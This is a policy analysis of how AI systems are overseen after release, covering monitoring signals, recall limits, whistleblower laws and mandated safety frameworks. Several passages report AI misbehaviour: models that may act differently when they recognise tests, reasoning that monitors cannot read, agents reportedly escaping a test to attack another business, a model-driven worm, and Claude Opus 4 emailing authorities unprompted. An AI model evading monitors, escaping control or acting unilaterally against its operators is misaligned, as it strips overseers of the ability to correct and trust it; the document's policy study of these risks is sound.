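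Hospitals can find failures in AI systems without incident reports. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The program ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% its developer had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The researchers needed only the program's predictions and the patients' outcomes, so their method would work for any architecture. The method is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because there is often no definite outcome to check its answers against.

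### Signals that depend on design

The data that developers monitor differ in how well they would survive a paradigm shift:

| Signal | What a monitor needs | After a change in design |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries and losses | Someone who connects the harm to the system | Still works |
| Complaints | Users who notice a problem and know whom to tell | Still works |
| Records of actions, such as payments or changes to files | Logs that the system cannot alter | Still works if the system acts through ordinary software |
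| Inputs and outputs | Access to them, and filters that recognise danger | Filters may need rebuilding |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning in readable language that reflects what the model is doing | May disappear |
| Internal activity of the network | Methods for interpreting that kind of network | Researchers may have to start again |

The Code of Practice suggests methods from both ends of this list, including collecting complaints and monitoring chains of thought that companies hide from the public. These are only examples, so a signatory whose new model produced no readable reasoning could still comply by using other methods.

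It is less certain whether those methods would be good enough. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring. Records of actions can show that an agent copied a file but may not show why, and a system could do nothing suspicious until it was too late to stop it. The records are also only as reliable as the place that stores them, as the faked logs in the Hugging Face breach showed. A developer of an unreadable system would want to keep logs on separate computers that the system could not reach.

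Complaints would remain useful, although people cannot complain about deception they have not noticed. People can now send complaints directly to regulators. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for individuals and businesses to report breaches by providers that the AI Office supervises, and another for companies that build on general-purpose models.

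### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. A developer cannot replace a model this way once people have downloaded its weights. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them.

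The logs of a downloaded model stay on users' machines, but the developer can still search forums, software repositories and malware for signs of misuse. If it finds any, it can publish a corrected version, but the people misusing the model have no reason to install it. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. An order to recall the model would not stop such a worm.

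EU legislators have partly accepted this limit. Under the Omnibus's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, the corrections a provider must make after misuse depend on how it released the system, for example as open source. This is fair to developers, who should not have to make corrections they cannot make, but it leaves the weakest duty to correct on the systems whose misuse is hardest to stop.

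The main remedy has to come before the weights are public. The Code suggests staged release, in which a developer first offers a model to vetted users through its own servers, then widens access as monitoring data come in. This would catch some problems, but not those that appear only after users remove the safeguards.

Whether an AI system can be recalled depends on its architecture, even though a law on recall need not mention architecture. The largest models today need expensive hardware, so most of their use is on a few companies' servers. If a small team found a way to run an equally capable system on a laptop, users might keep their own copies. The team could then obey every monitoring rule and still be unable to switch those copies off.

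### Systems that change after release

When an AI system keeps learning after release, its developer will find it difficult to say what behaviour to expect. Suppose the developer compares each week's error rate with the previous week's and investigates any increase of more than 5%. If the error rate grows by 1% a week, it will never trigger an investigation, yet after a year it will be 68% higher. The developer could detect this gradual increase by rerunning a fixed set of tests and comparing the results with those at release. It would have to do so for every copy that learned separately, and any copy that recognised the tests might behave differently during them.

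The law on when changes to a released AI system require a new assessment is still developing. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. American law has allowed something similar for medical devices since late 2022, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Both arrangements suit a device that retrains on new scans within set limits, but not an agent meant to acquire abilities that its developer did not foresee.

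Correcting the agent is also harder. A developer can restore a saved earlier version, as OpenAI did, but the customer will lose everything useful the agent has learned since. Companies that depend on the agent may resist the change, especially if their own copy has caused no trouble.

### Sharing usage data with governments

A company that assembled a group of small models could monitor the whole group, and if the group were a high-risk system, Article 72 would require the company to examine how the parts worked together. No single company could do this for agents from several companies, so someone would have to combine the companies' data.

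In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop propose that governments help monitor AI systems after release by combining information on where companies have integrated models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Officials could then relate harm to the amount of use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that existing authorities could deal with some of the risks that adverse event reporting uncovers, so new regulators might not always be necessary.

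Monitoring raises a privacy objection because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and political views. A government with access to those conversations could use them against its critics. Even data that a company stores for safety may not stay private. In May 2025 a federal judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. Governments also protect their own data from monitoring. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, for example, exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces that use high-risk AI.

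Companies could give officials statistics about conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic's Clio tool, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations without personal details, group similar ones and discard groups too small to protect users' privacy. This works well for common uses, but it removes the rare cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. If the smallest group that officials could see contained 1,000 conversations, 20 people planning an attack would not appear in the data. Developers would still have to look for such cases themselves.

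After the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn over heart risks, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to build a system that searches for side effects without waiting for reports. In that system, Sentinel, insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the agency's queries and normally return only summary results. AI developers could answer regulators' questions in a similar way, whatever the architecture of their models. The regulator would need a way to check the answers, because the developer, unlike an insurer, would be reporting on its own product.

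### Systems that never reach the market

Post-market monitoring can miss AI systems that are never put on the market. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Putting a system into service can include a company's own use of it, so an employer that built its own high-risk hiring tool would be covered. A system that a company built to trade on financial markets would not normally be covered, because it would not normally be on the high-risk list.

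The Code of Practice goes somewhat further by requiring signatories to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing or using it, as well as before they sell it. But a trading firm that had never offered a general-purpose model would have no reason to sign.

An AI system used only inside the company that developed it also generates no customer complaints, and outsiders who lose money to an internal trading system may blame an ordinary market fall. Because every copy runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can keep excellent logs and shut the system down at once. But unless the law gives regulators access to those logs, they can learn of a problem only from the company's own staff.

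## Protection for whistleblowers in AI companies

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. A law can give whistleblowers a reporting channel, such as a hotline or an anonymous form. It can also forbid employers to retaliate against them and offer them a reward, usually a share of any fine. California and the European Union provide channels and protection from retaliation, the main bill in Congress would provide only the protection, and American securities law provides all three.

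Whistleblowing depends very little on AI architecture because it draws on whatever insiders know. An engineer can report that managers ignored a failed safety test whether the system is a transformer or uses an architecture that has not been invented yet. Employees can also recognise dangers that legislators did not foresee when they decided which events an incident reporting rule should cover.

It matters how many people know. If *n* people know about a danger, and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

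1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a problem has a 5% chance (*q*) of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99% with 100 people, 40% with ten and 14% with three. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues may encourage one another or each wait for somebody else to speak. Legal protection works mainly by raising *q*, which helps less when few people know. Doubling *q* to 10% would raise the chance of a report with three people only to 27%.

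### Cases at AI companies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also stopped people from revealing that they had signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press.

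In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

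In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, so a lot depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

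Some information reaches journalists instead of officials. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations. Publicity led to a quick change in this case, but neither SB 53 nor the bill in Congress expressly protects an employee who goes to the press.

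### Who the laws protect

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), they may report violations of SB 53 and any specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the disclosure.

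The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered contractors, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis. San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September removed contractors, board members and most employees from the definition of a whistleblower. Criticism of these amendments is fair about contractors, who do much of the safety testing at AI companies, but overstates the effect on ordinary employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. A junior engineer is therefore protected when telling the state that the company hid an incident or broke its published safety framework, but no longer when warning about a danger that breaks no law.

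California can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation at work. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act on a report or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Office opened an anonymous tool for reporting breaches of the Act in November 2025, about eight months before the directive expressly covered those breaches.

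Of the three, the proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, depends least on AI architecture. It has no threshold for compute or revenue, and its definition of AI includes any artificial system that can "learn from experience". It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any business. These workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement, damages and twice their lost pay.

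A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, but could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* supports the court option because it would let an unfriendly administration delay a case but not block it indefinitely.

The bill had not left committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

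### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the government in June 2026 that the company's agents might escape from a test and attack another business, as they did in July. California's general whistleblower law would have protected the employee only if they could point to a violation. SB 53 would have protected a covered employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). LawAI fears that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from speaking up.

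New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and sets no minimum number of victims. Illinois has used similar wording since 2025. But a court might not consider a break-in at a software company a danger to health or safety.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only reports of breaches of law. But the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, so neglecting a serious danger may itself be a breach. This doesn't help employees whose company makes a dangerous system that the Act doesn't classify as risky.

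The federal bill would cover dangers to national security, public health and public safety. However, it refers to a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that this wording is new to federal whistleblower law. A company could cite almost any response as a defence. OpenAI, for example, made repairs before it resumed testing in July. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces the problem, but people outside the team making repairs may have little basis for that belief. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which seems unlikely to weaken the bill.

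They and Sayidali and colleagues identify other gaps:

- Outside researchers who test models without pay are not covered, although a company can cut off their access if it dislikes their findings.
- The bill does not say whether cancelling someone's equity counts as retaliation.
- It makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but does not forbid companies to impose one. Employees who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable may still obey it.

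American securities regulators addressed the last problem with a rule that bars anyone from impeding whistleblowers, including through such agreements. In the 2024 financial year they brought a record number of cases under the rule, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that the bill should cover breaches of a company's own safety procedures. It gives the example of OpenAI employees who complained in 2024 that the company had rushed the testing of GPT-4o.

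Even when the law protects whistleblowers, their warnings may achieve little. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

### Evidence from other industries

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care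 differs from other industries in other ways too. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed after exposing the fraud.

Internal channels also seem useful. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports by employees of over 900 American public companies. Companies that used their reporting systems one standard deviation more had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. This may be because well-run companies both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that many internal complaints are a sign of a bad company.

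*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% were insiders. Half first reported internally, but at least 83% eventually reported outside their organization. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them; the range reflects missing information. The sample includes only people who became known for speaking up, so it can't show what stopped others from doing so.

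The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker report that it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. It is unclear how much of this the agency would have recovered anyway.

Copying the programme for AI would be difficult while penalties are low. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty is $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. A warning about a danger that breaks no law would produce no penalty and therefore no reward. Beri and Baker recommend large sanctions and suggest AI whistleblowers may need more than 30%. But they found signs of a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases and of a financial one in 27%, although few of the whistleblowers had used a process that could pay them.

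### Trade secrets and mistaken alarms

Companies worry that whistleblowers will reveal valuable secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might take unfair advantage of the protections. The concern is stronger for some AI secrets than for ordinary business secrets, because leaked model weights could themselves be dangerous.

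The risk of exposing trade secrets is a better argument for secure official channels than for protecting fewer people. Federal trade secrets law already gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI points out that California's SB 53 does not require the state's channels to keep reports confidential, which should worry companies as much as whistleblowers.

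Employees will sometimes be wrong, especially about an ambiguous test result. The usual legal standard, a reasonable belief, protects employees who make honest mistakes but not those who invent accusations. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as officials rarely act on them, but agencies need staff to sort the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. According to the agency, two individuals sent more than 14,000 of those tips. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but would need staff who could understand them.

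### When few insiders understand the danger

SB 53's whistleblower provisions, like its reporting duty, would not cover a small team that built a powerful system cheaply. The federal bill would cover the team but might not change much. In a company of ten friends who all own shares, a whistleblower would lose money and friendships, and everyone could guess who had spoken. There is little evidence about such teams, since most of Beri and Baker's cases involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees.

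In a large company, one engineer might know that agents have access to a sensitive network and another that they ignored restrictions in a test, while neither sees the danger. At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which suggests that people who know only a part seldom become successful whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors interview employees and ask them to check their employer's declarations against what they know. An employee could then expose a false declaration without understanding the whole project. This would be harder with a group of small models from several companies, whose employees may never have met.

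If an AI system keeps learning after deployment, a customer's staff may notice a change in it before the developer does. The federal bill would protect these staff from retaliation by their employer because it covers the use of AI as well as its development. SB 53 covers only employees of frontier developers. If a system's reasoning is unreadable, even insiders may not know what it is planning, but they can still report that managers released it despite bad test results.

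Whistleblowers are most valuable when a developer never releases a system, but AI may reduce the number of people who know about such a system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company that uses AI systems to expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Some thought leaks by insiders would help spread news of the models' capabilities.

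Those leaks require insiders who understand the work. If 100 people follow a company's most important research today and only three do after automation, the chance of a report falls from over 99% to 14% under the earlier formula, even if each person is as willing to speak as before. The three might well be executives with large equity stakes, although at least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were executives.

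AI systems might report some dangers themselves. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about apparent fraud when it had the tools to do so and was told to act boldly. But a developer could train a model not to do this, and the model might misunderstand what it saw. A more dependable remedy would be to require companies to give a minimum number of safety staff access to the records of automated research and enough time to read them.

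## Published safety frameworks and transparency duties

Employees can more easily show that their company is cutting corners if it has already written down what it is supposed to do in a safety framework. Leading AI developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California, New York and Illinois have since made them mandatory for large frontier developers, and the EU's Code of Practice requires them from providers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter.

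### What a framework contains

Most safety frameworks are sets of conditional promises. The company picks some severe risks, defines the capabilities a model would need to create them, and says how it will test for those capabilities and what it will do if it finds them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in the biological and chemical category if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" model, it promises safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides.

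These promises have sometimes affected what companies do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant danger level. In April 2026 it offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that the restricted release was consistent with the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies have signed, but that another company might have released the model.

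### How the mandate works

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Each company decides how to address these topics, but it must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a breach of either duty.

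A company can therefore break the law by failing to keep a strict promise, while a competitor that promised much less and kept its word would comply. This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague promises. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Legislators softened the mandate before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law also omits an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits, which would have started only in 2030 to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

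The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company chooses its own criteria, but it must justify them to the AI Office and include a safety margin for errors such as tests that underestimate the model's abilities. The danger levels it sets must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can already do.

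| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions, from 2028 | Unredacted to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Report on each model | Public, at release | Public, at release | Public, at release, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format | Unredacted to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
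| Internal use | Risk summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | The same as New York | Risks must be acceptable before the company continues to develop or use the model |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance, from 2028 | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
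| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The state laws differ slightly in wording. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" it. New York also bars large frontier developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and charges them for the new office's running costs. These fees should give the office a steadier budget than annual funding from the legislature would.

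American rules make more of a company's safety framework public, but EU officials receive more of the underlying evidence. An EU model report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Officials can use these samples to check whether the company has interpreted its results correctly. Californian officials see only the public summary unless the state investigates.

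The maximum penalties also differ greatly. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so California's fine would hardly affect a decision about when to release a product. The state penalties may still matter indirectly, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could embarrass it and help people who sue it for negligence.

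### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

According to Wilson Sonsini, each year a large frontier developer hires an independent auditor and gives it all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The text the Illinois General Assembly considered also bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the result.

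But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants usually hired their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was often above. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

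The Gujarat study is good evidence that audits can change what companies do, and that who hires the auditor matters a great deal. Illinois has adopted audits without the random assignment of auditors or the central fund to pay them. Its rule against payment by results helps a little, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Auditors in Gujarat also had a number to measure, while an AI auditor will more often have to decide whether a company did "appropriate" testing.

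### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI: six state bills, including the three that became law and California's vetoed SB 1047; the EU Code; the Seoul commitments; and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures, such as protection for model weights.

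These rules differ in which models and risks they cover. The American bills focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Michigan's bill would apply to models that cost over $5 million in compute, if the developer had spent $100 million on such models in the past year. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 put only three models above the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 15 more above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Those estimates rely on limited public information, so the true numbers may be higher.

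CSIS attributes the agreement among the nine texts largely to the same researchers, campaigners and companies working on several of them, so it does not amount to nine independent endorsements. For example, Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU Code. CSIS also describes the common measures as a minimum that everyone involved could accept. Stricter ideas tended to drop out. The power to order a full shutdown appeared only in SB 1047, and New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

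Still, the pattern is encouraging for anyone who wants rules that outlast today's AI, because the nine texts are most similar on how developers should manage risk, which depends little on architecture. They differ most on which models to cover, which depends heavily on architecture.

### Frameworks after a change in design

The duty to assess and disclose should still apply if AI moves to a new paradigm, because SB 53 refers to "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which any kind of AI might have. Some of the required details would become pointless, but they would do little harm. For example, a Californian transparency report must list the languages a model supports, and the developer of a system that did not use language could write "none".

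The companies' own tests and safeguards are more likely to fail if AI architecture changes. Developers test for biological danger partly with written questions, for instance about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. A system that directed laboratory robots without using words might fail every question and still be more dangerous than a chatbot that answered them correctly. Experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without the AI would still work, but they are slower and cost more.

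Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* proposes a safeguard that depends on a model's design. The 2025 version sets two levels for models that might deceive people and undermine human control. At the first level, it proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. The second level covers models that could evade such a monitor, and Google DeepMind said that safeguards for them needed further research. If a new kind of model had no readable chain of thought, the company could not use the monitor and would have to rely on methods it had not yet developed.

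A company can easily rewrite its safety framework because no legislature has to vote, and a state law would require it to explain the change publicly. The EU Code goes further. It requires companies to reassess their frameworks every year, or sooner if a material change in how they develop models could make the risks unacceptable. Companies must also use their model reports to inform the AI Office of developments that materially change the risks. The Code's examples include much more efficient architectures and chains of thought that are harder for people to read. These reports could give European officials some of the earliest official warning of a paradigm shift.

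But the warning would have to come from a company the Code covers. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page says the safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. A small team that built a powerful system cheaply would not normally have to tell the AI Office anything unless the Commission designated its model. The state laws would not require it to have a framework either.

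If a system keeps learning after release, SB 53 lets its developer decide when it has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but requires the developer to explain in its framework how it decides. This avoids writing a technical definition into law, but a developer could set a high threshold to avoid reporting. The Code calls for an updated report when a model's abilities change materially and, for a company's most capable models, usually at least every six months. A regular deadline seems better suited to gradual change because nobody has to identify when the system changed enough to need a new report.

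The Code also tells companies to consider a model's interactions with other AI systems, including collusion. That would help with a group of small models if a company covered by the Code made them. The state laws would not help, because each model would fall below their compute threshold.

### Do companies keep their published promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used only public information to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security but didn't disclose it. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and this is an argument for mandatory disclosure.

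Other scorecards give similarly low marks. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– for how well it kept the Seoul commitments and every other leading developer a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave the highest-scoring company 34%. These groups campaign for stronger safety measures and chose their own criteria, so the gaps they identify deserve more weight than the exact grades.

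Voluntary disclosure can also decline. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and added less open companies. None of these studies compares companies before and after a legal mandate, so they show why legislators might want one, but not whether one works.

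An early dispute about compliance with SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving staff, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that its tests suggested this model could not. It acknowledged that the requirement's wording was ambiguous.

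The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules: the company that drafted an unclear sentence is also the first to interpret it. A court might interpret it less generously, because judges must read SB 53 liberally in favour of its purposes, and the law's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. However, only the Attorney General can bring the question to court. Without the law, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of hypocrisy, not of a legal violation.

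### Evidence from restaurants and water suppliers

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, is the best-known study of whether disclosure protects people. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade, usually A, B or C, near the entrance. Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions in the county with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and found that the grades reduced admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Inspection scores also rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene.

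Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader checked this result with more complete data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen even without the grades. They also found the same apparent benefit when they applied the same method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have helped, but the fall in admissions is no longer good evidence that they did.

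Research on drinking water gives more support to disclosure. A 1996 federal law required American water suppliers to report their violations to customers every year, and the larger ones had to mail the report to each household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). They estimated that the mailed reports reduced violations among large suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Households can't easily switch to another water supplier, so the suppliers were probably responding to embarrassment, complaints or fear of stricter regulation. AI developers might respond to the same pressures.

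The water suppliers, however, were reporting violations of limits that the government had set, so a customer who read that a supplier had exceeded the limit for lead did not need to know how dangerous lead is. A reader of an AI framework has to judge both whether the company's limits make sense and whether it kept to them, and few members of the public can do either.

### Disclosure without a required level of safety

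*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

ARI does not give examples, but there are several:

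- In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of its framework's main risks.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and did not publish its safety report until several weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental.
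- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

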